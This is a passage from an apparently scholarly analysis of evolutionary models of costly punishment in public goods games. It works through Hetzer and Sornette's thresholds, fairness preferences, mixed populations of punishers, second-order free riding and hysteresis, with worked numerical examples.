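The threshold of 0.125 depends on comparing players with their own group-mates. If what counts is a player's own earnings, undercutting stops paying as soon as 0.6 − 9k falls to zero, which happens at k = 1/15, or about 0.067. The general formula is

own-payoff threshold = (n − g) / (n(n − 1)r)

Darcet and Sornette's earlier model, in which players maximise their own expected gain, implies the same threshold for a player who expects everyone else to give more. Hetzer and Sornette also reach this formula but use it to describe how much self-regarding players are willing to punish.

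Between 1/15 and 1/8, the two measures disagree. The table shows what happens when one player gives one unit less than the rest.

| k | Change for the undercutter | Change for each other member | Undercutter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

At k = 0.05, undercutting earns the undercutter more money and improves its position relative to the others, while at k = 0.2 it does neither. At k = 0.1, the undercutter loses money but the others lose more. Biologists call such behaviour spiteful because it harms both the undercutter and the others. It can spread only if losing less than one's rivals counts as success.

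Selection on relative payoffs can favour spite even when cooperation is the best choice for everyone. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) give an example with two actions, A and B, in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*. Two players who choose A earn 4 each, and two who choose B earn nothing. If they choose differently, the A player earns 1 and the B player earns 2. A purely self-interested player would always choose A, which earns more than B whatever the other player does. Yet a B player earns more than an A player when they meet, so if the two are the whole population, B is the evolutionarily stable action and both earn nothing.

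### Why the multiplier matters for only one threshold

The multiplier g appears in the own-payoff threshold but not in k†. Withholding a unit lowers every member's return from the pot by the same g/n. This loss reduces the undercutter's own earnings but doesn't change the differences between members. Duersch and colleagues show that the shared benefit cancels out of the payoff difference in any two-player public goods game where both players benefit equally, however benefits depend on contributions, leaving only the difference in the players' costs.

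If the multiplier in the running example rises from 1.6 to 3, each unit contributed returns 0.75 to every member. Withholding a unit then saves only 0.25, so the own-payoff threshold falls from 0.067 to 0.028, while the relative-payoff threshold stays at 0.125. If the multiplier rose above 4, contributing would be profitable in itself, and a self-interested player would give everything even without the threat of punishment. Under relative-payoff selection, contributions would still fall to the minimum unless k was above 0.125. One equation in Hetzer and Sornette's derivation contains the multiplier and is the own-payoff condition, but the formula for k that they draw from it gives the relative-payoff threshold.

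The multiplier matters in other models of punishment, which use the own-payoff comparison. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) applies the replicator dynamics to a contribution game with fines and finds two stable states if either the multiplier or the fine is large enough. The population then becomes cooperative only if it starts with enough cooperators. The same is true of the running example under the own-payoff comparison. Suppose k is 0.1 and people give either 20 or nothing. If a share x of the population gives 20, contributors earn 2 + 30x on average and non-contributors earn 20 + 6x, so contributing spreads only if x is above three quarters. A k of 0.1 is therefore enough to protect full contributions against a few defectors, but not to establish them in a population that mostly gives nothing.

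Group size also affects the two thresholds differently. With r = 3, k† always falls as the group grows. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the own-payoff threshold rises from 0.067 in a pair to 0.078 in a group of three, returns to 0.067 in a group of four, and keeps falling in larger groups. A larger group has more punishers, but it also returns less of each contribution to the contributor, and between two and three players the second effect is stronger. Darcet and Sornette's formula predicts that the evolved k also rises and then falls with group size, and their simulations reproduced the pattern.

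### Who competes with whom?

The threshold depends on whom people compete with. Hetzer and Sornette compare each strategy with the population average in their general equations, but in the contribution game they compare each player with the other members of the group. The two comparisons are the same only if the group is the whole population.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended evolutionary stability to cases between these extremes. Its test compares a single newcomer's earnings with the average earnings of everyone else, including people who never meet the newcomer. Suppose that N people form random groups of four and the newcomer gives one unit less than the rest. The newcomer's earnings change by 0.6 − 9k. The three other group members lose 0.4 + k each, but the average loss among all N − 1 others is only 3 ×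 (0.4 + k)/(N − 1). Giving less stops being an advantage at the following values of k.

| Population size | Threshold for k |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.068 |
| Very large | 0.067 |

With only 40 competitors, the threshold has already dropped close to the own-payoff value, and almost the whole spiteful range has gone. Heydon's *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* discusses the mechanism, which the philosophers Forber and Smead call the spite effect. Individuals don't interact with themselves, so a lone undercutter meets only contributors, while contributors sometimes meet the undercutter. In a small population this difference is large and gives harmful behaviour an advantage. Corrections for finite populations vanish in this game as the population grows, though Neill (2004) warns that this isn't true of every game.

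Hetzer and Sornette's assumptions can support either competition across the whole population or competition within groups. They describe players who meet once and know nothing about one another's past, as in experiments that form new groups of strangers after every round. If those players compete with everyone in a large population, the threshold should be about 0.067. But Hetzer and Sornette prefer another interpretation, in which one step of the model stands for many interactions within a group over roughly a lifetime. Competition with group-mates is more plausible there, for example if they share a limited supply of food. Their earlier simulation, in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009), included this kind of competition by tying the amount each player must consume to the rise in the group's average wealth. A player whose earnings lagged behind the group's average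 growth lost wealth, and died when it ran out.

Competition between groups works in the opposite direction. At k = 0.1, withholding one unit lowers the undercutter's payoff by 0.3 and each of the other three members' payoffs by 0.5, so the group loses 1.8. If groups that earn more also grow faster or replace poorer ones, the undercutter's small lead inside the group may matter little. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a public goods experiment in which competition between groups greatly increased contributions, even though it was only as strong as competition within groups. The value of 0.125 therefore applies when people compete mainly with members of their own group.

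### When giving more than the others pays

Hetzer and Sornette state that giving more than the others never pays in relative terms, provided that a group has at least two members and punishment costs its target more than the punisher. This is true in the running example but not in general. A player who gives one unit more than the rest changes their lead over each of the others by

−1 + k × (r − (n − 1))

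This is positive if r is greater than n − 1 and k is greater than 1/(r − n + 1). For example, in a group of four with r = 5, giving more than the others puts a player ahead once k is above 0.5. The player gives up the extra unit but can then punish three people who gave less, and the damage to them outweighs the cost.

Punishment can itself improve a player's relative position. A player who spends 1 unit to punish someone takes r units from that person, which lowers the average earnings of the n − 1 other players by r/(n − 1). If r is greater than n − 1, that average falls by more than the punisher spends. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, acknowledge that punishment could be called spiteful because it lowers the earnings of both parties, but they call it altruistic because it improves the relative position of everyone else in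 the game. In the running example, r equals n − 1, so the punisher's earnings and the average of the others both fall by 1 unit.

When punishing others puts people ahead, they have a reason to punish anyone they can, whatever that person contributed. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* makes a similar point about real groups, where members can use a norm of cooperation or equality to justify punishing people who simply have more than they do. Under Hetzer and Sornette's rule, however, players may punish only those who contributed less than they did. Someone who wants to gain by punishing must therefore contribute more first, so competition within the group pushes contributions up.

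Under relative-payoff selection, a pair has no range of stable contribution levels. With two players and r = 3, a player gets ahead by giving less than the other if k is below 0.5, so contributions fall to the minimum. If k is above 0.5, a player gets ahead by giving more, and contributions climb to the maximum. A group can sustain many different shared levels only if it has three or more members and k is below the point at which giving more puts a player ahead.

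## Why do self-regarding populations stay below the threshold while fairness-minded ones cross it?

The formula for the regime threshold does not include people's preferences. In the running example, a population that punishes at k = 0.25 can keep its contributions up even if every member wants only money, because anyone who gives one unit less than the rest loses 1.65 units. Preferences can therefore determine whether a population defects or coordinates only by affecting k. Hetzer and Sornette argue that self-regarding people end up with a k below 0.125, while fairness-minded people, meaning those averse to disadvantageous inequity, end up above it.

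### Preferences as conditions of satisfaction

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a dislike of inequality is a term in the utility function that people maximise. Hetzer and Sornette instead treat a preference as a condition for an agent to be satisfied. An agent keeps its contribution and its k until the condition fails, then changes them.

- A self-regarding agent objects when it earns less than it did in the previous period.
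- A fairness-minded agent objects when it gives at least as much as another member and earns less, or gives more and earns no more.

A fairness-minded agent doesn't mind earning more than others, or earning less than someone who gave more. Suppose four players each gave 15 last period and earned 29. This period, one of them gives only 5.

| k | Each of the three who gave 15 earns | The one who gave 5 earns | Who objects if all are self-regarding | Who objects if all are fairness-minded |
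|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.5 | 30.5 | The three | The three |
| 0.1 | 24 | 26 | All four | The three |
| 0.2 | 23 | 17 | All four | Nobody |

Stronger punishment removes the fairness-minded players' complaint because it leaves the low contributor with less than the others. Self-regarding players still object, because they have all earned less than in the previous period and lose more as k rises. A population that keeps adjusting until nobody objects therefore has a reason to settle on strong punishment only if its members are fairness-minded.

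### How firm are the bounds on k?

Hetzer and Sornette put the k of a self-regarding population between 1/15 and 1/8. The lower figure is the own-payoff threshold, at which undercutting stops earning the undercutter more money. They present it as the solution to the self-regarding condition of satisfaction, but it doesn't follow from that condition alone. A group whose members give the same amounts in every period satisfies the condition even at k = 0, because nobody's earnings ever fall. If one member then gives less, the others earn less than before and are dissatisfied, whatever the value of k. To get 1/15, we also have to assume that the population comes to punish just enough to remove the temptation to undercut.

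The upper figure also depends on Hetzer and Sornette's assumption that a self-regarding player defects, and so expects everyone else to give more. Putting that expectation into the condition for the best relative payoff gives a k of exactly 0.125. They thus assume defection in order to show that the population can't escape it. The self-regarding condition also allows a higher k. Four players who each give 15 in every period, with a k of 0.5, earn 29 each time and have no reason to object.

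What the algebra does establish is that the own-payoff threshold is always the lower of the two:

(n − g) / (n(n − 1)r) < 1 / ((n − 1)r − 1)

If success means getting ahead of one's group-mates, a population that punishes only just enough to make undercutting unprofitable in money stays in the defection regime. This holds for every group size, every positive multiplier below n and every punishment efficiency above 1.

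The bound for fairness-minded populations is firmer. In the running example, if contributions differ, the highest contributor can earn more than the lowest only if k exceeds 0.125 by an amount that depends on the other two members.

| Contributions | Nobody has a fairness complaint if |
|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 5 | k is above 0.125 |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | k is above 0.25 |
| 15, 5, 5, 5 | No value of k is enough |

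In the last group, the lone high contributor finishes 10 units behind the others whatever k is, because each extra unit of k reduces that player's payoff by 30 units through punishing the other three, and reduces each of theirs by 30 as well. So a k above 0.125 is necessary for satisfaction in a group with unequal contributions, but not always sufficient.

When members of a group contribute equally, they earn the same, and fairness-minded members have no reason to punish anyone. This is true even if all four contribute nothing, which is how Hetzer and Sornette's populations start. The preference for fairness has no effect until contributions differ, and in the model, mutation keeps them unequal.

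Dissatisfaction doesn't by itself raise k. Someone who gives more than others and earns less could respond by giving less, as the inequity-averse players did when they couldn't punish. The algebra shows only that a population with unequal contributions can't be satisfied while k is below 0.125. Whether k rises past that point depends on how dissatisfied people change their behaviour, which the algebra doesn't determine. Hetzer and Sornette's statement that agents "are forced to switch" into the coordination regime to satisfy their preferences therefore goes further than the algebra does.

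### Why would a self-regarding player punish at all?

In a game that strangers play once, a self-regarding player has no reason to punish, because the contributions are already fixed and the players will never meet again. If one member has given 10 units less than the rest, a player with a k of 0.1 spends 1 unit on punishing the shortfall and gets nothing back. Keeping that unit is better, so the best k is zero. If everyone knows this, nobody contributes, because nobody expects to be punished.

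The figure of 1/15 is therefore how much punishment self-regarding players must face before they stop undercutting, not how much they would choose to inflict. Competition with group-mates doesn't give them a reason to punish either, because in the running example punishing doesn't improve the punisher's payoff relative to the average of the others.

Darcet and Sornette acknowledge that punishing is itself a sacrifice for the group, a problem they call second-order cooperation. They answer that people punish out of habit rather than calculation. In their view, selection over many generations set this habit at the level that a calculation about contributions would have produced. This explains why someone might punish without a reason, but it makes the result depend on what selection favors rather than on what self-regarding people want.

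In an early version of their simulation, from 2009, Hetzer and Sornette also found that self-regarding agents punished weakly, and that even this weak punishment disappeared without selection pressure. The design partly explains the result, because a self-regarding agent changed its k only when its profit fell short of what it had to consume. If agents start with no contributions and no punishment, and don't need to consume anything, they never have a reason to change.

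### The best contribution when others' choices are unknown

The threshold tells us when undercutting a uniform group stops paying. Real players choose without seeing the other contributions, so their best choice depends on q, the share of the other members whom they expect to give more than they do. In the running example, giving one more unit changes a player's relative position by 8kq − 1. The 1 is the unit given up, and 8k is what the player gains if all the others give more and so punish the player less. If they all give less, the extra punishment costs both sides 3k and changes nothing. The best contribution is where the gain and the loss cancel out:

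q = 1 / (8k)

At k = 0.125, q is 1, so the best choice is to give less than everyone else. At k = 0.2, q is 0.625, so the best choice is the 37.5th percentile of expected contributions, the amount that 62.5 per cent of the others exceed. The best choice rises to the median at k = 0.25 and the 75th percentile at k = 0.5.

The best contribution to aim for depends on whether giving too much or too little leaves someone further behind. Someone who gives one unit more than a uniform group falls 1 unit behind, whatever k is, while someone who gives one unit less falls 8k − 1 units behind. At k = 0.2, giving too little leaves them only 0.6 units behind, so it makes sense to aim low. At k = 0.5, it leaves them 3 units behind, so it makes sense to aim high. The two mistakes are equally bad only at k = 0.25, where aiming for the middle is best.

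Players who want to earn as much as possible, regardless of what the others earn, face a different calculation. One more unit costs them 0.6 after their own return from the pot, spares them 9kq in punishment and costs them 3k(1 − q) in punishing others. Their best contribution is where

q = 0.25 + 0.05/k

The table compares the two for a player who thinks each of the others is equally likely to give any amount from 0 to 20.

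| k | Best contribution for relative payoff | Best contribution for own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 13 |

Between 1/15 and 1/8, the range that Hetzer and Sornette assign to self-regarding populations, a player who cares only about money gives something, while a player trying to earn more than the others gives nothing. The claim that self-regard traps people in defection therefore depends on measuring success against group-mates, even though a self-regarding player is supposed to be indifferent to what others earn.

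### Where the value of 0.25 comes from

For any group size and punishment efficiency, the condition for the best relative payoff is

k = 1 / (r + 1 − n + q(n − 2)(r + 1))

Hetzer and Sornette assume that players in the coordination regime aim for the median, so that half the others give more. Setting q to one half gives

k = 2 / (n(r − 1))

With n = 4 and r = 3, this is 2/8, or 0.25. "Defection or coordination" calls this the evolutionarily stable propensity to punish among fairness-minded people and reports the same median value in its laboratory data.

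With a smooth spread of expectations about the other contributions, matching the median is best only when k is 0.25. Hetzer and Sornette describe the derivation in reverse, saying that matching the median is best throughout the coordination regime and that k settles at 0.25 as a result. When the other three contributions are known, the median is best for any k between 0.1875 and 0.375, but only because the share of three people who give more can't take values between a third and two thirds. Hetzer and Sornette also cite Black's theorem in support of the median, but that theorem is about majority voting, and the players in this game don't vote. It says that the median voter's favourite option beats every alternative when voters like options less the further they are from their own favourite.

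At any value of k other than 0.25, contributions drift as long as they vary. Suppose players always expect contributions to be spread evenly from 5 units below the current average to 5 units above it. At k = 0.2, everyone aims for the 37.5th percentile, which is 1.25 below the average. If the average starts at 10, it falls to 8.75, then to 7.5, and so on. At k = 0.5, everyone aims 2.5 above the average and contributions climb. At k = 0.25, the average stays where it is. The drift would stop if contributions became identical, and the common level could then last at any k above 0.125, but the model assumes that mutation prevents this. With this kind of lasting variation, a population needs a k of at least 0.25, twice the regime threshold, to keep contributions from falling.

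In their article, Hetzer and Sornette present equation 18 as the solution to equation 17, but equation 18 follows from equation 15, the condition for the best relative payoff. Equation 17, which contains the multiplier, is the own-payoff condition that Darcet and Sornette had used earlier. This slip in the printed derivation doesn't affect the value of 0.25.

If we solve the own-payoff condition at the median instead, we get k = 0.2. Darcet and Sornette obtained this value from the formula

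k = 2(1 − g/n) / ((n − 1)(r − 1))

"Defection or coordination" averages over all the members of a group rather than assuming that players aim for the median. On average, a randomly chosen member has half the others above and half below. The paper then looks for the k at which giving slightly more neither gains nor loses money on average.

The two formulas' values, 0.2 and 0.25, are hard to tell apart in noisy data, but a higher multiplier would widen the gap. If the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 3, the own-payoff value would fall to about 0.08, while the relative-payoff value would stay at 0.25. Hetzer and Sornette suggest changing the group size or the punishment efficiency as tests, but these would be less informative, because both formulas predict a lower k when punishment is more efficient and, beyond groups of three, when the group is larger.

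### Simulating one preference at a time

Neither formula explains how a population would reach a particular k. Hetzer and Sornette address this in a companion simulation, where agents don't hold beliefs or calculate best replies. Groups of four agents play the running example repeatedly, and each agent has a contribution, a k and a preference. After each period, every agent consumes an amount equal to the group's average profit, or a tiny fixed minimum if that is larger. An agent whose accumulated wealth falls below zero dies. Its replacement inherits a contribution and a k close to the average of the survivors, with richer survivors counting for more.

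An agent whose condition of satisfaction fails changes both its contribution and its k by random amounts of at most 0.005, up or down, so this rule doesn't push k upwards. But selection favours agents who do better than their group-mates, because consumption rises with the group's average profit and an agent can build up wealth only by earning more than that average. The simulation therefore tests the relative-payoff version of the theory. Hetzer and Sornette got essentially the same results with two other selection rules, one in which the poorest agent in a group sometimes died and one in which a whole generation died together.

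In the first set of runs, all agents in a population had the same preference and started with no contribution and no punishment. Each run lasted 10 million periods, which is tens of thousands of generations, since agents lived for about 160 periods on average. Hetzer and Sornette compared seven preferences, which differ in whether agents look at earnings alone (inequality) or at earnings together with contributions (inequity). If two people do 70 and 30 per cent of the work and split the earnings equally, someone averse to inequality has no complaint, but someone averse to inequity may.

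| Preference | When an agent objects | What happened to k |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | It earns less than in the previous period | Stayed low, between 0 and 0.2, without settling |
| Disadvantageous inequity aversion | It gives as much as the others or more, but earns less | Settled at about 0.25 |
| Advantageous inequity aversion | It gives as much as the others or less, but earns more | Rose far above 0.25 without settling |
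| Inequity aversion | Either of the two cases above | Rose far above 0.25 without settling |
| Disadvantageous inequality aversion | It earns less than the others | Rose far above 0.25 without settling |
| Advantageous inequality aversion | It earns more than the others | Rose far above 0.25 without settling |
| Inequality aversion | Its earnings differ from the others' by more than a set margin | Stayed low with a wide margin, kept rising with a narrow one |

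The self-regarding agents in the simulation remained weak punishers, which supports the general claim that self-regard leads to weak punishment. But their k did not stay between 1/15 and 1/8, the bounds that the algebra was supposed to set. Selection pulled it towards zero, below 1/15, while their random changes took it as high as 0.2, above 1/8. The agents kept changing k because their earnings could fall at any level of punishment.

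Disadvantageous inequity aversion led to a stable k, but advantageous inequity aversion did not. This is surprising because people with either preference dislike much the same outcomes, in which one member gives more than another and earns less. The main difference is that high contributors change their behaviour in the first case and low contributors do in the second. The result therefore seems to depend on who adjusts as well as on what people consider unfair.

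To see how fairness-minded agents reached a punishment level (k) of 0.25, Hetzer and Sornette followed eight groups for 5 million periods. Below 0.125, some members were always dissatisfied, so k kept changing at random until it crossed the threshold. Between 0.125 and 0.2, agents died more often. They consistently earned enough to cover their consumption only above 0.2. Agents were wealthiest near k = 0 and near k = 0.25, but over time those near 0.25 passed on their traits more often, until their level of punishment became the norm.

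This fills a gap in the algebra by showing that random changes can carry a dissatisfied population across the threshold. It is weaker evidence that populations move toward 0.25 whether they start above or below it. All these runs began at zero and moved in small steps, so a population that stopped changing once satisfied would tend to stop near the lower edge of the satisfactory range. Runs that began with a k of 0.5 or 1 would show whether punishment also falls to 0.25.

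Hetzer and Sornette also ran the simulation with k fixed at values from 0 to 1, using fairness-minded agents who started with contributions close to 10. After 20,000 periods, contributions were near zero when k was below about 0.125. Above that point they rose steeply with k, then levelled off once k reached about 0.25. This matches the threshold and fits the calculation that contributions tend to fall when k is between 0.125 and 0.25. The same calculation implies that contributions should rise when k is above 0.25, but in the simulation a higher k made no further difference, perhaps because satisfied agents stop changing. Among the values of k that kept contributions at their highest level, agents spent the least on punishment at about 0.25.

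The exact numbers are less secure than the general pattern. In the 2009 version, Hetzer and Sornette compared five of these preferences over a million periods. Again, only disadvantageous inequity aversion produced moderate punishment close to the level seen in experiments. But the most common k was about 0.2 rather than 0.25, and the jump in contributions also came near 0.2 instead of 0.125. That version used a different rule for consumption, and agents changed their contributions only when their profits didn't cover consumption. Hetzer and Sornette cited the own-payoff value of 0.2 as support for the simulation in 2009, and the relative-payoff value of 0.25 in 2013.

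## How many other-regarding members does a mixed population need?

Hetzer and Sornette give every member of a population the same propensity to punish. In a mixed population, how much a free rider loses to punishment depends on how many punishers there are. Suppose people from a large population meet at random in groups of four. A share x of them are other-regarding, which here means that they always give 20 and punish at k = 0.25, the level at which Hetzer and Sornette's fairness-minded populations settled. The rest are self-regarding and never punish. Each punisher spends 5 on every member who gives nothing, and that member loses 15. If the self-regarding members give nothing, earnings depend on how many of the group's four members are other-regarding.

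| Punishers in the group | Each punisher earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 19 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | −7 | 13 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

In an evenly split group, everyone ends up with 6, much less than the 20 they would have kept if nobody had given or punished. Punishers end up with more than the defectors in their group only when they outnumber them. In a large population, however, each type's success depends on its average earnings across all groups.

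### If self-regarding members never give

Each punisher among a player's three companions adds 13 to the player's earnings if the player is also a punisher, and takes away 7 if the player is a defector. A player meets 3x punishers on average, so

- a punisher earns −7 + 39x;
- a defector earns 20 − 21x;
- the punisher's advantage is −27 + 60x.

The advantage is positive when x is above 27/60, or 0.45. As in the stag hunt, the outcome under the replicator dynamics depends on the starting point. A population that starts with 46 per cent punishers ends up with only punishers, while one that starts with 44 per cent ends up with none.

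To get the general formula, count gains and losses per unit of contribution. A punisher gives up 1 − g/n by contributing and spends k on each of the (n − 1)(1 − x) defectors it expects to meet. A defector loses rk to each of (n − 1)x punishers. The two types earn the same when

x = 1/(r + 1) + (1 − g/n) / ((n − 1)(r + 1)k)

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) derives an equivalent formula for any cost of punishing and any fine. In the running example it reduces to 0.25 + 0.05/k. Harsher punishment lowers only the second term, so punishers always need more than a quarter of the population. Below a quarter, there are more than three defectors for every punisher. Each unit of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by three times as much as the punisher's, so with more than three defectors to punish for every punisher, each punisher loses more than each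 defector.

### If self-regarding members give when it pays

People who care only about money would not go on defecting once punishment made it unprofitable. A self-regarding player who withholds 20 saves 12, after allowing for the smaller pot, and expects to lose 15 to each of 3x punishers, or 45x in all. Giving is the better choice when x is above 12/45, or about 0.27. In general,

x = (1 − g/n) / ((n − 1)rk)

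This is the own-payoff threshold divided by k, here 1/15 divided by 0.25. When fewer people punish, each must punish harder to make defection unprofitable.

The other self-regarding players don't affect this choice, because their contributions change neither the saving nor the fine. All self-regarding players therefore start giving at the same threshold. Just below it, only the punishers give and the average contribution is 5.3, while just above it everyone gives 20.

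*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes two effects of punishment, which correspond to the two thresholds. Punishment can reduce free riders' success relative to that of punishers, or it can make free riders contribute. The second effect takes fewer punishers, because they don't have to earn more than defectors. They only have to make defecting less profitable than contributing, and once everyone contributes, they no longer spend money on punishment.

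| Propensity to punish (k) | Share needed if the rest never give | Share needed if the rest give when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.125 | 65% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 13% |
| 1 | 30% | 7% |

Larger groups need a smaller share of punishers, provided every punisher punishes every defector. In groups of ten with the same multiplier and k = 0.25, the two thresholds fall to about 34 and 12 per cent.

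The threshold of 27 per cent also depends on players knowing how common punishers are but not whether their own group contains any. If they know that too, a single punisher is enough to make the other three members give, however selfish they are, whenever k is above 0.2. At k = 0.25, for example, the fine of 15 exceeds the saving of 12. Cooperation in the population then has no sharp threshold and rises gradually with the number of groups that include a punisher. If 10 per cent of people are punishers, 34 per cent of groups have at least one, and if 30 per cent are, 76 per cent do.

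This is an example of Camerer and Fehr's (2006) general argument, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, that a minority of either type can decide the outcome if its behaviour gives the majority a reason to act in the same way. In the running example, without punishment, one self-regarding member of a group of four can stop the three inequity-averse members from giving. With punishment, one member who is known to punish can make three self-regarding members give. The proportions of the types matter less than which type can change the others' best choice.

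### Free-riding on the punishers

Once everyone gives, nobody needs to punish, so a person who gives 20 but would never punish earns 32, the same as a punisher. Such a person is a second-order free rider, someone who pays their share of the common pot but leaves others to pay for enforcing contributions. In the model where self-regarding members give when doing so earns them more, all of them are second-order free riders above the threshold.

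Someone who starts defecting when everyone else gives saves 12 and loses 45x, as before, where x is the share of punishers. Full cooperation therefore withstands a few defectors as long as punishers make up more than 27 per cent of the population, and any mixture of punishers and second-order free riders above that level can last. Between 27 and 45 per cent, the outcome depends on what the non-punishers are already doing. Cooperation holds if they give, but if nearly all of them defect and change only by copying whoever earns more, the punishers lose ground.

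These earnings don't keep the share of punishers above 27 per cent. While everyone gives, selection favours neither punishers nor other givers, so their shares change only by chance, a process biologists call neutral drift. In *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) point out that a population can lose many of its punishers this way without any visible effect until defectors appear.

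Occasional defectors make matters worse because punishing them lowers a punisher's payoff. A punisher therefore earns less than a non-punishing giver whenever any defectors are present, and Sasaki and Uchida show that the ratio of punishers to other givers falls each time the population drives out a few defectors. We can work out how fast it falls in the running example. Suppose everyone gives, 60 per cent of people are punishers, and then 1 per cent of the population, drawn from both types alike, begins to defect. Once the defectors have gone, the punishers' share is about 59.8 per cent. An intrusion of the same size takes them from 40 to about 39.4 per cent. If they are at 30 per cent when the intrusion begins, they fall below the threshold before they have removed the defectors, and cooperation collapses. In a population that starts with 60 per cent punishers, cooperation collapses after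 between 65 and 70 intrusions.

The collapse isn't inevitable, because new punishers may appear as well as new defectors. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, studied a similar model in which people share a fishery or forest and may sanction those who take too much. They found that cooperation breaks down if only defectors keep appearing, but can survive under some conditions if punishers, non-punishing givers and defectors all do. In the running example, suppose small numbers of newcomers arrive continually. If they are split equally between the three types, cooperation still collapses. If only one in twenty defects and the rest are split equally between the two kinds of giver, the punishers' share can settle at about 48 per cent.

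Punishing people who don't punish doesn't solve the problem, because this second round of punishment is also costly and people can free-ride on it in turn. The same is true at every further level. Sethi and Somanathan add that field studies offer little support for such second-round punishment. Some suggest that communities are unlikely to sanction members who fail to sanction others, and in some places people explicitly rule it out.

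Sasaki and colleagues consider pool punishment more promising. Members pay into a fund for punishing free riders before the contribution game begins, and those who don't pay can be punished themselves. This exposes second-order free riders even when everyone contributes to the common pot. It is harder to explain why people would initially accept that failing to pay into the fund is wrong. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that people infer guilt from punishment, so an early, arbitrary punishment creates the rule it appears to enforce. They don't test this conjecture.

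Their paper also suggests that cooperation may last better if a few free riders remain, because punishers and non-punishers then behave differently. This helps only if the difference benefits the punishers. When individuals punish at their own expense, however, the remaining free riders make the punishers poorer.

Sasaki and Uchida's solution is to exclude defectors from the pot instead of fining them. In a group with three givers and one defector, this raises each giver's share of the pot from 24 to 32. If exclusion never fails and costs an excluder 2 per defector, their formulas imply that full cooperation withstands a few defectors when at least 21 per cent of the population are excluders. Between 21 and 50 per cent, occasional defectors increase the excluders' share of the population at the expense of other givers, and above 50 per cent they reduce it, so it stays near one half. Excluders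 gain because they never split the pot with a defector, while other givers sometimes do because their group has no excluder. The result depends on defectors being easy to spot. If excluders have to pay to monitor others even when everyone contributes, non-excluding givers again earn more than they do.

### Sudden collapse and dependence on history

A population can lose punishers for a long time while contributions stay at 20. In the model where self-regarding members give when it pays, everyone earns 32 as long as punishers make up more than 27 per cent of the population. At 26 per cent, the self-regarding members stop giving. Their average earnings fall to 14.5 and the punishers' to 3.1, which brings the population average down from 32 to about 12. This is lower than the 20 people earn when nobody gives or punishes, because the punishers still spend money on punishment and the defectors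 lose three times that amount. The average returns to 20 only as the punishers disappear.

Outside events can cause the same collapse. Suppose everyone gives and 40 per cent are punishers, so that a defector expects to lose 18 to punishment and saves only 12 by not giving. If punishment is temporarily half as strong, the expected loss falls to 9 and defection spreads. Once most punishers have gone, restoring punishment to full strength doesn't bring cooperation back, because a lone punisher among defectors earns −7 while the defectors earn almost 20. The population is now in the basin of attraction of the other stable state, an example of hysteresis, in which the present state depends on past conditions.

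Sethi and Somanathan use this mechanism to explain why communities sometimes destroy resources they had long protected. Closer contact with the outside world may weaken local sanctions, since people shunned at home can find company or trade elsewhere. It may also raise the price of the resource or bring in better equipment, both of which make overuse more profitable. These gradual changes have little visible effect at first, but they shrink the cooperative state's basin of attraction. Once the population falls outside it, the norm breaks down quickly, and reversing the changes doesn't restore it.

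Hintze and Adami (2012) found the same pattern in simulations where willingness to punish could evolve (*Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*). Each of the 1,024 players inherited a probability of contributing and a probability of punishing, and played in randomly formed groups of five. More successful players had more offspring, and mutation sometimes replaced one of the probabilities with a random number. A defector punished by all four other group members lost 0.8 times the contribution it had withheld.

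Hintze and Adami calculated that contributing pays when the multiplier is above

5 − 4p

where p is the share of companions who punish. This is the same balance between saving and fine that gave the threshold of 27 per cent, solved for the multiplier instead of the share of punishers. When they held p fixed in the simulations, the multiplier at which players contributed half the time closely followed the formula.

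When p could evolve, players at a multiplier of 3 neither contributed nor punished. At a multiplier of 4, they contributed about 70 per cent of the time and punished about 20 per cent. At 5, they almost always contributed, so there was hardly anyone to punish, and the inherited probability of punishing began to drift. This drift can undo cooperation when the multiplier is close to the critical value, about 4.15 in these runs. If the share of punishers falls by chance, the multiplier needed for cooperation rises, and defectors can return. The population can switch back just as quickly once a large enough group of punishing contributors appears by chance. Hintze and Adami therefore expect populations near the critical value to alternate between the two states.

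To test for hysteresis, the researchers slowly raised and then lowered the multiplier. Players kept defecting well past the critical value as the multiplier rose, but switched from cooperation to defection near that value as it fell. The gap between the two paths was much smaller when players couldn't punish.

Punishment can therefore make both defection and cooperation more persistent. Contributors who punish are at a disadvantage among defectors because they have so many people to punish. In the running example, a lone giver who doesn't punish would earn more than the surrounding defectors if the multiplier were above 4, while one who punishes at k = 0.25 would need a multiplier above 7.

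The critical value of 4.15 doesn't apply to the running example, where punishment is much harsher. A defector facing three punishers there loses 2.25 times what it withheld, so a multiplier of 1.6 can be enough. The feedback does still apply, because successful punishment removes the selection that keeps punishers common.

### When the types see different games

How a population evolves may depend on why people cooperate as well as on how many do. In *Coexistence of Strategies and Culturally-specific Common Knowledge*, Antoci, Sacco and Zarri model a population of three types who meet in pairs and see the same encounter as different games. One type sees a prisoner's dilemma and never cooperates. Another sees an assurance game (a stag hunt) and may cooperate or defect. The third has other-regarding payoffs and always cooperates. Both the types and their actions spread according to the replicator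 dynamics.

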